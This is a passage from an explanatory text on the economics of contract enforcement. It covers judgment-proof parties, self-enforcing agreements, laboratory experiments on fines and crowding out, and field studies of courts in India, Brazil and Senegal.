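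Another option is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but has an expected cost to others of only about $100,000. Anyone willing to pay that $100,000 should be allowed to run the plant, but requiring $2 million in assets would exclude many of them. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, Shavell (2005) again found that both policies can exclude people whose participation would be worthwhile.

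Courts can also hold someone richer liable, such as an employer or a parent company. According to Shavell, this reduces risk to the extent that the richer party can control what the poorer one does. Safety regulation works even on firms with no assets if the regulator knows which precautions to require. However, firms that follow the rules still don't pay for the harm they cause. Prison can deter people who have nothing to lose financially, but it is expensive for everyone else.

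### Anonymity, borders and bargains that courts refuse

A cheat whom nobody can identify also escapes payment. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that earlier writers treated this problem and insolvency as the same thing, and propose separating them. The difference matters when a court sets damages, because higher damages can make up for the cheats whom nobody identifies, as long as those who are identified can pay. Higher damages achieve nothing if the identified cheats already lose everything they own, or if victims never identify any cheats.

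A buyer who wins a case at home against a foreign seller may still have to ask a court in the seller's country to collect the money. If the buyer has an 80% chance of winning at home and then a 50% chance of collecting abroad, a claim for damages of 30 has an expected value of 12 before legal costs.

Courts also deliberately refuse to enforce some agreements, such as those between firms to fix prices. A smuggler can't sue a customer who doesn't pay. Agreements between governments are hard to enforce because no court above them can seize their property. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its authority, and it has no police force to carry out its judgments. Even so, smugglers often pay each other, and governments keep many of their treaties.

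### Self-enforcing agreements

In a *self-enforcing agreement*, the parties keep their word because they value future dealings with each other. The basic condition in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) is that a party stops cooperating only if the immediate gain from stopping is greater than the expected present value of continuing.

Suppose there is no court, and Bill and Rose bring new caps to swap each time they meet. After every meeting, they will meet again with probability δ. Each follows a strategy called *grim trigger*, giving a cap every time until the other player keeps one, and never giving again after that. The payoffs from each swap are the same as before.

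If Bill keeps his cap today, he gets 3 instead of 2, so he gains 1. In every later meeting he gets 1 instead of 2, so he loses 1 each time. The expected number of later meetings is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the cap doesn't pay if this number is at least 1:

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

Cooperation can therefore last if the chance of meeting again is at least one half. Rose's threat to stop giving is believable because once Bill always keeps his caps, the best she can do is keep hers. The threshold rises with the temptation to cheat. If a player who kept a cap while the other gave one got 5 instead of 3, the immediate gain from cheating would be 3. Cooperation could then last only if the players expected at least three more meetings, which requires δ to be at least 3/4.

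The calculation assumes that a later payoff is worth as much as the same payoff today, and that neither player knows which meeting will be the last. If both knew, they would keep their caps at that meeting, since they would have no future dealings to protect. They would then have nothing to lose by keeping them at the meeting before, and so on back to the first.

A δ above one half makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Bill expects Rose to keep her caps forever, he should keep his too, however often they will meet. Under grim trigger, a single cap lost in the post could also end the swaps for good. The players could avoid this by forgiving and starting again, but a player who expects forgiveness has less reason to cooperate.

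Self-enforcing agreements have a great advantage over contracts because the parties only need to observe a breach, not prove it in court. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) note that good verifiable measures of a worker's performance are hard to find. An employer and a worker who see each other every day may not need such measures.

### How courts can strengthen or weaken private agreements

A court too weak to enforce an agreement alone can still make a self-enforcing agreement easier to keep. Suppose the expected damages for keeping a cap, qt, are 0.5, which is less than the gain of 1, so both players would cheat in a single swap. In repeated swaps, the damages cut Bill's immediate gain from cheating from 1 to 0.5. His loss in each later meeting is still 1, because when both players keep their caps, the damages they owe each other cancel out. He now needs to expect an average of only half a later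 meeting to keep the agreement, and the threshold for δ falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) models a firm that promises a bonus for work whose value both sides can judge but no court can verify. In the model, if the firm refuses to pay a bonus that the worker has earned, the worker never trusts it again. The firm therefore keeps its promise only if the bonus is no larger than the present value of the profits it would lose by breaking it. In their numerical example, a firm that discounts future profits at 5% per period can credibly promise the ideal bonus of 1. At 7% it can promise only about 0.89, and at 10% nobody would believe any promise of a bonus. A higher discount rate can also represent a greater chance that the relationship will end.

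Suppose a court can also verify some measure of the work, such as the number of items produced. This is an imperfect guide to the worker's contribution, since a worker can produce more by neglecting quality. If a contract based on the measure alone is profitable, the firm has less to lose by breaking its promise, because it can fall back on that contract. At a discount rate of 8%, with the other numbers from the paper's example, a firm in the model that can offer only a promised bonus earns a profit of about 0.056 per period. When the verifiable measure is just good enough to make all such promises worthless, profit drops to about 0.023. The worker is no better off, because the firm in this model pays only enough to match the worker's other options.

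If the measure is too poor to support a profitable contract on its own, improving it has the reverse effect. A better measure, combined with the bonus, makes the relationship more valuable, so the firm has more to lose and can promise a larger bonus. The same happens if workers would refuse to sign even a formal contract with a firm that had cheated them. Whether courts replace trust or support it therefore depends on how well a party can do with court-enforced contracts after breaking its word.

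### Law as a guide to private punishment

In these models, only the victim punishes the cheat. This isn't enough to deter cheating when the victim provides too little of the cheat's business. Suppose a seller can gain 150 by cheating one of two regular customers, and each customer's future business is worth 100 to the seller. A boycott by the victim alone would cost the seller only 100, but a boycott by both customers would cost 200. The second customer may not join, however, because they have lost nothing and may think the seller had a good excuse.

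Milgrom, North and Weingast ask why formal legal institutions exist if reputation can keep traders honest. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast offered one answer in *What Is Law?* (2012). Their model has no police or bailiffs, and private individuals punish only by boycott. Each buyer has a personal view of which acts are wrong, so buyers acting alone would often boycott different sellers, or boycott at different times. An institution that publicly classifies acts as wrongful or not lets them boycott the same seller at the same time. Buyers take part even when they lose something by it, because taking part helps maintain a system that protects them too.

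On this account, a judgment can be useful even if the court has no power to collect. But the people who might join a boycott must hear of the judgment and be able to recognise the cheat, so a seller who can start again under a new name has little to fear. The rules must also be close enough to buyers' own views of right and wrong that they think the system is worth supporting. Hadfield and Weingast argue that legal rules tend to be public, general and stable partly because people deciding whether to join a costly boycott need to predict what others will treat as a wrong.

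## Experiments on how people respond to enforcement

The theory described so far predicts that people break fewer agreements when they are more likely to be penalized for it, and that repeated dealings can sometimes replace a court. Economists and legal scholars have tested both predictions, usually by having people trade for small sums under rules the experimenter sets.

### Trading without a court

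Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, compared experimental markets with and without an outside enforcer. Where nobody enforced contracts, most trades began with a private offer, and the two sides split the gains equally. Traders who supplied poor quality lost the relationship, and this threat had a powerful effect on quality. Relationships that lasted had generous terms and high quality from the start. Brown and colleagues liken such a market to a set of "bilateral trading islands". Where contracts were enforceable, most trades were one-off deals that began with a public offer, and traders didn't care whom they dealt with.

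This looks much like the repeated cap swap, except that the traders found their own partners. It also shows that even when people can trade without a court, having one gives them the freedom to deal with whoever makes the best offer.

Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, ran a market where suppliers were scarce and could easily find other work. Long-term relationships sustained high effort there too, which suggests that suppliers' good behaviour does not depend on the difficulty of finding another partner.

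People keep agreements partly to secure future business, but many also return favours and punish unfair treatment even when this leaves them worse off, which economists call *reciprocity*. Fehr, Gächter and Kirchsteiger (1997), in *Reciprocity as a Contract Enforcement Device*, tested whether reciprocity could enforce contracts. They found strong effects and large gains from trade when both sides of the market could respond to how the other had behaved. When only one side could respond, the effect depended on the details of the financial incentives. In the desk sale, the seller can respond to a generous price by doing better work. The stronger result would need a buyer who can also reward or punish the seller after the desk arrives.

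Enforcement by courts may weaken cooperation that rests on reciprocity. Fehr and Gächter (2000) argued in *Fairness and Retaliation* that explicit incentives may displace voluntary cooperation, an effect called *crowding out*. Crowding out occurs when a penalty or a payment weakens someone's other reasons for doing the right thing.

### A court that works some of the time

Bohnet, Frey and Huck ran the best-known test of crowding out in contracts, reported in *More Order with Less Law* (2001). They had 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard play a version of Greif's game with a court added. The first player could stay out, in which case both players got 50 cents, or enter a contract. If the second player performed, both got $1.50. If the second player breached, a draw of cards decided whether the court would enforce the contract. If it did, the first player still got $1.50, and the second got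 $1.20 after paying damages and legal costs. If it didn't, the second player got $2.50 and the first only 20 cents.

If the chance of enforcement is p, a second player who breaches expects 250 − 130p cents, which is more than the 150 from performing when p is below about 77%. A first player who is sure of being cheated expects 20 + 130p cents, which is more than the 50 from staying out when p is above about 23%. Between these two figures, second players gain by cheating, and first players should enter even with a dishonest partner. Cheats therefore earn more than honest people, and Bohnet and colleagues assume that whichever trait earns more will spread. Below 23%, a first player should enter only with a partner who seems trustworthy, so honest people get more contracts and earn more than cheats. The model therefore predicts that, in the long run, enforcing contracts half the time will produce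 less honesty than hardly ever enforcing them.

The students played three rounds with p at 10%, 50% or 90%. In five of the six sessions they changed partners every round, and the counts for those sessions were:

| Chance of enforcement | Chances to trade | Contracts entered | Contracts performed | Average earnings per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 41 | 21 | $1.94 |
| 50% | 84 | 78 | 25 | $2.67 |
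| 90% | 42 | 42 | 36 | $2.96 |

Second players performed 51% of contracts at the lowest chance of enforcement (10%), 32% at the middle one and 86% at the highest. Players nevertheless earned less at the lowest chance than at the middle one, according to the earnings in the last column, which are calculated from the counts and the payoffs. At the lowest chance, about half of the first players stayed out, which earned a pair $1.00 in total, while even a broken contract earned a pair $2.70. If breach had destroyed more value, earnings could have been lowest at the middle level.

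All groups then played six more rounds at 10%. Second players performed 12 of 29 contracts in the first of these rounds and 26 of 34 in the last. Of the 69 second players, 33 began by breaching and later switched permanently to performing. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that weak enforcement can become as efficient as strong enforcement if people have time to adapt. The results don't fully support this, because 35 of the 69 first players still refused to enter in the last round. The best result at 10% in any group with changing partners was 7 completed contracts out of a possible 10, whereas the group at 90% completed 12 out of 14 in every round.

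The model also predicts that a group's history affects its behavior, with more honesty after weak enforcement than after medium enforcement. The Berkeley results fit this prediction. Over the last six rounds there, second players performed 82% of contracts in the group that started with 10% enforcement, 52% in the group that started at 90%, and 32% in the group that started at 50%. At Harvard the order was reversed, with 65% performed after a start at 10% and 88% after a start at 50%. The paper's statistical analysis of both universities together shows the predicted effect of history, but it covers only five groups of students.

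The explanation also has a problem. Honesty pays under weak enforcement only if first players can tell who is honest, and the paper's appendix shows that the prediction reverses without this information. The students were anonymous, and after each round they learned only the group's totals. Second players may have performed to encourage first players to enter in the next round. But in that case they should have cheated in the last round, and most of those who had the chance didn't.

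In the sixth session, the same eight pairs stayed together throughout. All eight completed their contract in the second-to-last round, and all eight first players stayed out in the last. Cooperation unravelled only in the last round, although theory predicts that it unravels earlier when players know which round is last.

So weak enforcement can be worse than none if it stops people from checking whom they deal with but doesn't stop their partners from cheating, and if people without a court would have found honest partners and traded with them. The lowest chance of enforcement in this experiment was 10%, so the comparison with no enforcement depends on the model.

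### Fines that parents treated as prices

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, but some parents came late, so a teacher had to wait with their children. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected ten or more minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

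Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late collections a week each. While the fine was in force, they averaged about 16. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17 and averaged almost 19 in the last four weeks. In the four other centres, the average drifted down from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini think that the fine gave parents information about the consequences of being late. The parents' contracts stated the opening hours but not what would happen to those who came late, so a parent could worry that a centre would eventually do something serious, such as exclude the child. Once there was a fine, parents had reason to think that nothing worse would happen. The weekly figures fit this account fairly well. Late collections fell slightly in the first week of the fine, to 6.5 per centre, then rose as parents found that they faced no further penalty. Parents would still have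 known this after the fine was removed.

The fine was also small. A baby-sitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so 10 shekels was close to the going rate for the extra care. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness. Their result comes from six centres in one part of one city, and they counted late pick-ups but didn't record how late each parent was.

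A French town later got the opposite result. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late collections fell from an average of about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had involved parents in designing the scheme and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and with the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. If Gneezy and Rustichini are right, the threat of exclusion matters, because parents had no reason to think that a fine was the worst that could happen. But the town introduced all these features at once and had no comparison group, so we can't tell from its figures which of them worked, or how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

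Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, studied the same question with contracts. Participants accepted a contract to do a tedious task and were paid at once. If they didn't do the work, they kept the pay and their partner had more to do. Some faced no penalty, some faced a penalty that was small compared with the extra work, and some faced one proportional to it. The penalty went to the partner, as contract damages do.

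Average performance was the same in all three groups, but the penalty had opposite effects on two kinds of people. Those whom a separate measure had classed as caring about others performed less when there was a penalty, and those classed as selfish performed more. In a fourth group, where the penalty went to the experimenter instead of the partner, it made people who cared about others more likely to perform. Kornhauser and colleagues infer that paying the victim feels like buying permission, whereas paying someone else feels like a punishment.

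*Fee vs Fine*, an undated experiment, found a similar split. Participants could take money, and some faced a penalty for it. A fine charged afterwards had no significant effect on the total taken, because some people took more and others stopped taking any. A fee of the same size, charged before people took money, reduced the total.

If crowding out depends on who is in the group, a replication with different people can easily give a different average. Two attempts to replicate the day-care result, one by Kornhauser and colleagues, produced mixed evidence, according to Hoeppner's *Compensation and Incentives to Breach* (2024).

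### Damages written into the contract

Liquidated damages, which the parties set themselves, could also work like a price. Wilkinson-Ryan (2010), in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, used web questionnaires to ask people for the smallest profit that would lead them to break an imaginary contract. Some read a contract that stated the damages. Others read the same contract without that clause and were told that "the law of contracts" would determine the damages. People were more willing to breach when the contract stated the damages. Wilkinson-Ryan attributes this to the clause making payment part of the deal, so that someone who breaches and pays has still done what the two sides agreed. When the contract states the damages, at least some people seem to accept something close to the idea, which Shiffrin rejects, that a seller promises either to deliver or to pay.

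People are often reluctant to breach a contract. In another experiment by Wilkinson-Ryan, reported in *Demand for Breach*, 27.9% of participants would not break a deal even for the highest payout on offer. Hoeppner points out that this experiment had no remedy for breach, so he included remedies in his own experiment with 510 people recruited online.

In Hoeppner's game, a sender could entrust tokens to a receiver, and the two could discuss it by chat first. If the receiver sent six tokens back, the sender ended up with eight and the receiver with six. The receiver then learned of another job, which paid between 10 and 41 tokens. A receiver who took it could send back only two tokens, which left the sender with four. Each receiver stated the lowest pay for which they would take the job.

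Some receivers faced no remedy if they breached, some had to pay the sender four tokens in compensation, and others had to pay a four-token fine that didn't go to the sender. Under both remedies, receivers were willing to breach for less than when breach was free. Self-interest can't explain this, because the remedies made breach more expensive. In a fourth group, the experimenter made up the sender's loss at no cost to the receiver, and this had no overall effect. Apparently, having to pay for breach did more to make it acceptable than knowing that the sender's loss would be covered. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Kornhauser and colleagues that participants did not treat a payment to the experimenter as permission to breach.

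More breaches can leave people better off overall. With compensation, the sender got eight tokens whether or not the receiver breached, and the receiver gained by breaching for any job that paid more than ten. Such breaches were efficient. Hoeppner concludes that compensation brings people closer to the behavior that economists assume. With the fine, receivers were also more willing to breach, but the sender lost four tokens when they did.

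Who proposes the damages may also matter. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Moral-Hazard Effect of Liquidated Damages*, Hoeppner, Freund and Depoorter (2017) found that people performed less well when the parties had written damages into the contract, and attributed this to resentment. In a later paper, Hoeppner describes this risk as applying to damages that one side sets alone.

*Are all contractual obligations created equal?* reports three survey experiments that kept the expected cost of a breach the same but varied its source. In some versions the contract was ambiguous, and in others enforcement was lax. Some contracts were negotiated and others were standard forms. These differences affected whether people said they would perform the contract, although in Becker's model a risk-neutral person would treat all the contracts alike.

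### Small stakes

An obvious objection to these experiments is that the stakes were small. Students in Bohnet and colleagues' experiment earned about $15 in 45 minutes, Hoeppner's participants earned $9.56 on average, and the contracts in Wilkinson-Ryan's questionnaires were imaginary. Keeping a promise is easy when breaking it would earn only an extra dollar. If conscience matters less when a firm could save a million dollars by breaking a contract, a penalty would also have less of it to crowd out. Bohnet and colleagues consider their short sessions a strength because behavior changed within nine rounds, but this addresses concerns about the length of the experiment rather than the small stakes.

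The experiments also leave out most of what makes enforcement difficult. Participants didn't have to discover a breach, prove it or find the other party's assets. Hoeppner made compensation automatic because almost everyone who could claim it in an earlier experiment had done so, but real victims of a breach often don't sue.

When penalties are larger and already familiar, people seem to respond much as Becker assumed. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection in a Series of Experiments* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of being caught went up. Drivers with convictions for violence or property crime ran more red lights than others, but they responded just as strongly to a higher fine. In Israel at the time of the day-care study, the fine for running a red light was 1,000 shekels, a hundred times the fine for collecting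 a child late. Drivers also already knew that running a red light was an offense punished by a fine, so they were very unlikely to see a higher fine as the price of a service.

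## Field studies of penalties and courts

In an experiment, participants know the penalty for cheating and usually the chance of having to pay it. Outside the laboratory, people have to guess both, and a court may take years to reach a decision. Field studies examine whether penalties still deter people under these conditions, and how loans, purchases and sales change when courts get faster.

### Certainty, severity and delay

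Most of the research on real penalties is about crime. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, a review for economists, reports that studies of police presence consistently find a deterrent effect, whether a city hires more officers or sends the ones it has to particular places. Lengthening prison sentences that are already long has at most a modest effect. Nagin thinks studies of the death penalty provide no useful information about deterrence. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a one-page bulletin based on another essay by Nagin, states more bluntly that even a draconian punishment is ineffective if criminals think there is only a slim chance of getting caught.

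This seems to contradict Becker's model, in which risk-averse offenders respond more to severity than to certainty. But the evidence on severity comes mainly from adding years to long sentences, which offenders would serve far in the future. If an offender discounts the future at 10% a year, doubling a sentence from 10 years to 20 makes it only 39% worse, while doubling the chance of conviction doubles the expected sanction. Getting caught also has consequences that don't depend on the sentence, such as losing a job. So we can infer little from the finding about long sentences about how people respond to fines and damages, which the offender pays all at once. The drivers in Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote's study did respond to higher fines.

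Criminologists generally rank the speed of punishment between its certainty and its severity. Speed matters for payments of money because anyone who owes money gains by paying later. Suppose a seller who breaches a contract will certainly owe damages of 30, but only after seven years and without interest. At a 10% discount rate, that debt costs the seller about 15 today. A court this slow that always awards damages therefore deters breach about as well as a fast court that awards them half the time.

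Tax enforcement can be tested more cleanly than criminal enforcement because a government can choose at random whom to audit. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

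The audits showed that evasion depended heavily on who had reported the income. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* put the evasion rate at 0.3% for income reported by a third party, such as an employer, and 37% for income reported only by the taxpayer. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so these rates imply that Danes evaded tax on about 2% of their income overall. Past audits and threatening letters affected only the income that people reported themselves.

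Kleven and colleagues argue that the standard economic model can explain all of this once it distinguishes between the two kinds of income. If an employer has already reported someone's wages, a tax return that misstates them will be caught even without an audit. The share of people audited is therefore a poor measure of p, the probability of paying the penalty. The same should apply to contracts. A seller who knows that a delivery company records every parcel has little to gain by lying about a delivery, even if buyers rarely sue.

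The tax authority assigned audits and letters at random, but not the kinds of income people earned. People who want to evade tax may look for work where nobody else reports what they earn, so requiring third-party reports of their income might not bring their evasion down to 0.3%. But auditors also miss some hidden income, most likely where they have no other record of it, so the true gap could be wider than the measured one.

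### Whether borrowers repay

The more convincing studies of courts' effects compare people within one country, where the law is the same for everyone but some courts work better than others. Comparing countries is a poor way to measure these effects, because countries with fast courts also tend to be richer and better governed in other ways.

In *Legal Reform and Loan Repayment*, Visaria (2009) studied a 1993 Indian law that set up special tribunals in which banks could sue borrowers who hadn't repaid. Until then, banks had to use the civil courts, which were slow. In 1985, 40% of the civil cases about liquidating assets in India's high courts had been pending for more than eight years.

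The tribunals applied the same debt law as the civil courts but followed a much stricter procedure, which Visaria described in a 2006 draft. Borrowers had thirty days to respond to a summons and had to submit a written defense by the first hearing. Before appealing, a borrower had to deposit 75% of the award. Each tribunal had a recovery officer, who could seize and sell a borrower's property or have the borrower detained. Of the six steps of enforcement, the reform changed the decision and the collection but not the agreement.

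To check that the tribunals were faster, Visaria took a random sample of 50 cases from the law firm of one large bank. The high court in Bombay took more than a year to issue a summons, while the tribunals took about four and a half months. Arguments began after an average of seven years in the high court and in less than half that time in the tribunals. The sample is small and all the cases came from one state, so it can't rule out that courts there were speeding up anyway. Some borrowers also got around the tribunals by applying to a government board for failing companies, because an application froze the case until the board decided.

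The main analysis relies on two arbitrary features of the law. Tribunals could hear only claims above 1 million rupees (about $20,000), a threshold that seems to have been chosen because it was a round number. They also opened in different states at different times. Five opened in quick succession from April 1994, but the Delhi High Court then ruled the law unconstitutional, and no new ones opened in 1995. The Supreme Court let the program resume in 1996, and every state covered by the law had access to a tribunal by 1999. Visaria could therefore compare how repayment changed on loans with more than 1 million rupees overdue and on loans with less, in states that had a tribunal and in states still waiting for one. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of anything that changed for all borrowers alike, such as a good year for the economy.

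The published article reports that the tribunals reduced late payment by 28% for the average loan. The 2006 draft had estimated a reduction of between 3% and 11%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The draft covered only loans that the bank had approved before the law took effect, so the improvement it found can't have come from the bank choosing better customers. Even on the same loan, borrowers were more likely to pay an installment on time if it fell due after a tribunal opened.

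This is close to a direct test of the theory of expected sanctions, because the borrowers' duties stayed the same and only the enforcement improved. It also suggests that even very imperfect enforcement can change behavior. By March 2003, the tribunals had disposed of claims worth 314 billion rupees and recovered 79 billion, about a quarter. However, the loan records all came from one bank, which lent to companies against collateral, and people with nothing to seize might have reacted differently.

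### Who gets credit

If borrowers repay more reliably, banks should be willing to lend more and charge lower interest. Visaria reports that the tribunals lowered rates on larger loans. But according to a later paper on the same reform, which Visaria co-wrote, this reduction was relative, since rates rose on average but less for larger loans.

von Lilienfeld-Toal, Mookherjee and Visaria (2012), in *The Distributive Impact of Reforms in Credit Enforcement*, explain why stronger enforcement might make credit more expensive. Suppose a reform lets banks recover half of a borrower's collateral where they used to recover a fifth. A firm with collateral of 1,000 can now credibly promise to repay 300 more than before, but a firm with collateral of 10 can promise only 3 more. Both want larger loans. Banks can't expand quickly, because they need loan officers who know the local borrowers, so the extra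 demand pushes up interest rates. A large firm still comes out ahead. For a small firm, the higher rate can outweigh the small improvement in its credit.

Their data on Indian companies fit this account. After the tribunals opened, the firms with the most tangible assets borrowed more and bought more plant and machinery, and the firms with the fewest did less of both. Interest rates on new loans rose for firms of every size. The rise was smaller after the first year but remained three years or more after a tribunal opened. Bank lending shifted from rural areas to cities, and banks opened new branches more slowly, especially in the countryside.

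Von Lilienfeld-Toal and colleagues reject another possible explanation, that small firms borrowed less because they wanted fewer loans. Default is a kind of insurance for a borrower whose project fails, and a small firm may not want a loan if the bank will certainly take its assets. They argue that lending would then have become safer for banks, so interest rates should have fallen. They acknowledge that the squeeze on small borrowers might disappear once banks have had time to train staff and open branches.

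Researchers can use Brazil's 2005 bankruptcy reform to test whether a better law helps without a good court. The reform was meant to give secured creditors (lenders with a claim on specific collateral) a better chance of recovering their money. The law was the same everywhere, but some courts had far more pending cases per judge than others, and creditors had to use the court where the borrower had its headquarters. In one southern state, bankruptcy cases took an average of 3.9 years, with large differences between towns.

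In *Court Enforcement, Bank Loans, and Firm Investment*, Ponticelli and Alencar (2016) model what creditors recover as the share the law entitles them to, multiplied by the share that survives the court's delays. Suppose a reform raises the legal share from 10% to 40%. In a court whose delays waste a quarter of the value, recovery rises from 7.5% to 30%. If delays waste three quarters of it, recovery rises only from 2.5% to 10%. The delays matter even for loans that never reach a court, because a borrower in trouble can offer the bank whatever it would get by suing, and the bank has no reason to refuse.

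Towns with congested courts may differ from other towns in many ways, so Ponticelli and Alencar needed a cause of congestion that had nothing to do with local business. They used a rule about which towns can have their own court. A town that is too small sends its cases to a neighbor, so a court with many small towns around it has more work. Courts with about 2.7 fewer such neighbors were 28% less congested. After the reform, secured loans per firm grew 5% more in the towns those courts served, the value of firms' output grew 2.3% more, and investment as a share of assets rose 0.46 percentage points more. Comparing neighboring towns on opposite sides of a court boundary gave similar results.

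The court data begin in 2009, four years after the reform, so the congestion figures could partly reflect the reform's effects. Ponticelli and Alencar checked them against older bankruptcy records, but only in one southern state. The figures for output and investment cover only manufacturers with 30 or more employees, so they can't show whether the smallest firms lost out as they did in India. A comparison between towns would also miss a nationwide rise in interest rates.

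### How firms buy and sell

A bank can ask for collateral, but a manufacturer that orders a custom part risks hold-up, where one side takes advantage of the other's investment to renegotiate the deal. Grossman and Hart's theory suggests that a firm facing this problem may do better to own its supplier. Boehm and Oberfield (2020), in *Misallocation in the Market for Inputs*, looked for this response in records of Indian factories from 2000 to 2013.

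They separated standard inputs, which have a market price, from inputs that a supplier typically has to tailor to the buyer. They measured the speed of each state's high court by the average age of its pending civil cases. The average was about four and a half years in West Bengal and Uttar Pradesh, and less than one year in Sikkim and Goa. Firms often take contract disputes directly to these courts.

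In states with slower courts, factories bought fewer tailored inputs and more standard ones. For each extra year of delay, materials' share of total cost fell by 1.67 percentage points more in industries that rely on tailored inputs than in those that rely on standard ones. Between the states with the fastest and slowest courts, that adds up to about 6 points. Factories in the affected industries also did more production steps themselves. For example, a frozen-chicken plant might buy feed and raise its own chickens instead of buying live ones.

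Slow courts may be a sign of some other problem in a state, so Boehm and Oberfield used the age of the court to predict its speed. When India created a new state from part of an old one, often because of an ethnic or nationalist movement, the new state's high court usually started without a backlog. Using court age gave similar or slightly larger estimates. Controlling for language and caste made little difference, which matters because new states might have closer-knit populations whose members trust each other without courts. A remaining weakness is that the measure of delay dates from the end of 2016, after the last of the factory records.

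Boehm and Oberfield estimate that if every state's courts were as uncongested as the best state's, manufacturing productivity would rise by about 4% in the average state and 8% in the states with the slowest courts. These estimates come from a model of how firms choose suppliers and depend on its assumptions; no reform has produced such gains. The finding about purchases is better supported. It concerns a cost that doesn't show up in a count of lawsuits, because a factory that makes its own parts has no supplier to sue.

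Lawsuits are also expensive for the firms that bring or defend them. In *The Speed of Justice*, Kondylis and Stein (2023) studied a reform in Dakar, Senegal, that required judges to finish pre-trial hearings within four months and let them reject cases at the outset. The court's six chambers adopted it at different times between November 2013 and March 2014. Using paper records of 5,297 cases, Kondylis and Stein found that the reform shortened the pre-trial stage by 46 days, from an average of 157. Judges held fewer hearings and set more strict deadlines.

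They found no sign that faster decisions were worse. Judges gave reasons of similar length and cited as many articles of law as before, and the parties were no more likely to say they would appeal. These measures are indirect, however, and cannot establish whether the right side won. Part of the gain in speed also came from rejecting more cases, which does little to help a claimant whose case deserved a hearing.

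Firms' monthly revenue fell by 8% to 11% when a case entered pre-trial. Some of this drop may have come from whatever led to the lawsuit, such as a large customer who stopped paying. A better estimate, which uses only the differences in speed that the reform caused, is that every 100 days in pre-trial cost a firm between 3.2% and 5% of its monthly revenue, so the 46 days saved would be worth about 1.5% to 2.3%. In a survey, firms blamed the time managers spent on lawsuits, along with debt and postponed investment. They said they would pay 50% more in legal costs for the faster procedure.

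The revenue figures cover only 582 of the 2,154 firms with cases, and only 277 firms answered the survey. The figures also measure the benefit only to firms that were already in court. A faster court may benefit firms that never go to court much more, if it leads their customers to pay on time, but the study wasn't designed to detect that.

### How long a claim takes, and who never makes one

For years, the World Bank report *Doing Business* was the usual source for comparing the speed of commercial claims across countries. The Bank stopped publishing it in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data. For its figures, local experts estimated how a standard hypothetical case would go in their country's largest business city. The contract enforcement case involved a claim of fixed value, a dispute over the merits and a court-appointed expert.

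The World Bank's estimate for trial and judgment in Senegal in 2014 was 420 days. Kondylis and Stein report that pre-trial hearings made up more than two thirds of the length of the average case in Dakar before the reform. As these hearings took 157 days, the average case must have lasted roughly 235 days at most. The two figures measure different things, since the World Bank's covers a dispute that both sides fought to the end and includes the time allowed for an appeal, whereas many real cases end early. At the request of Senegal's finance ministry, the Bank later used the Dakar study to lower its estimate to 390 days.

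Expert opinion is even less reliable for money recovered. The World Bank's experts estimated that secured creditors in Brazil would recover 0.4 cents on the dollar from an insolvent firm in 2006 and 12.1 cents in 2007. Ponticelli and Alencar know of no official Brazilian data on what creditors actually recovered. The new law was meant to produce such an increase, so experts who had read it would have expected an improvement whether or not creditors received any money.

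A national ranking also does not show how much court speed varies within a country. The World Bank ranked India 172nd out of 190 countries for enforcing contracts in 2016, but the average pending case was more than four times as old in India's slowest high courts as in its fastest.

Court records are more accurate about time, but they cover only the disputes that reach a court. In 2012, the Dakar court received 1,546 new civil and commercial cases. Payment claims in the study averaged about $135,000. India's tribunals didn't accept claims below about $20,000. Most of these studies' findings about faster courts therefore concern firms with large sums at stake. They may not apply to a customer who is owed $200, because a suit that small can cost more than it recovers however fast the court is.

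To count the people who give up on such claims, researchers have to ask the public about their disputes, including those that never reached a lawyer. Even a good survey would miss victims who never noticed a breach, and buyers and sellers who made no deal because they didn't expect a court to help them.

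## Field studies of trade without courts

Even firms that could easily afford a lawsuit often don't bring one. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) reports interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Seventeen made machinery and none made food or textiles, and Macaulay warned that the sample could well be biased.

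Buyers and sellers nearly always agreed on the goods and the price, but often on little else. A buyer sent an order form with terms in small print on the back, the seller replied with a form that had different terms, and neither read the other's. One maker of printed packaging checked samples of its orders from four years in the 1950s and found that between 59.5% and 75% of each year's sample had no agreed terms or no binding contract, even though the firm couldn't resell packaging with a customer's design on it. Seven people said their firms used a kind of supply contract that Wisconsin courts probably wouldn't enforce. None of them thought this mattered, including three company lawyers who knew the law.

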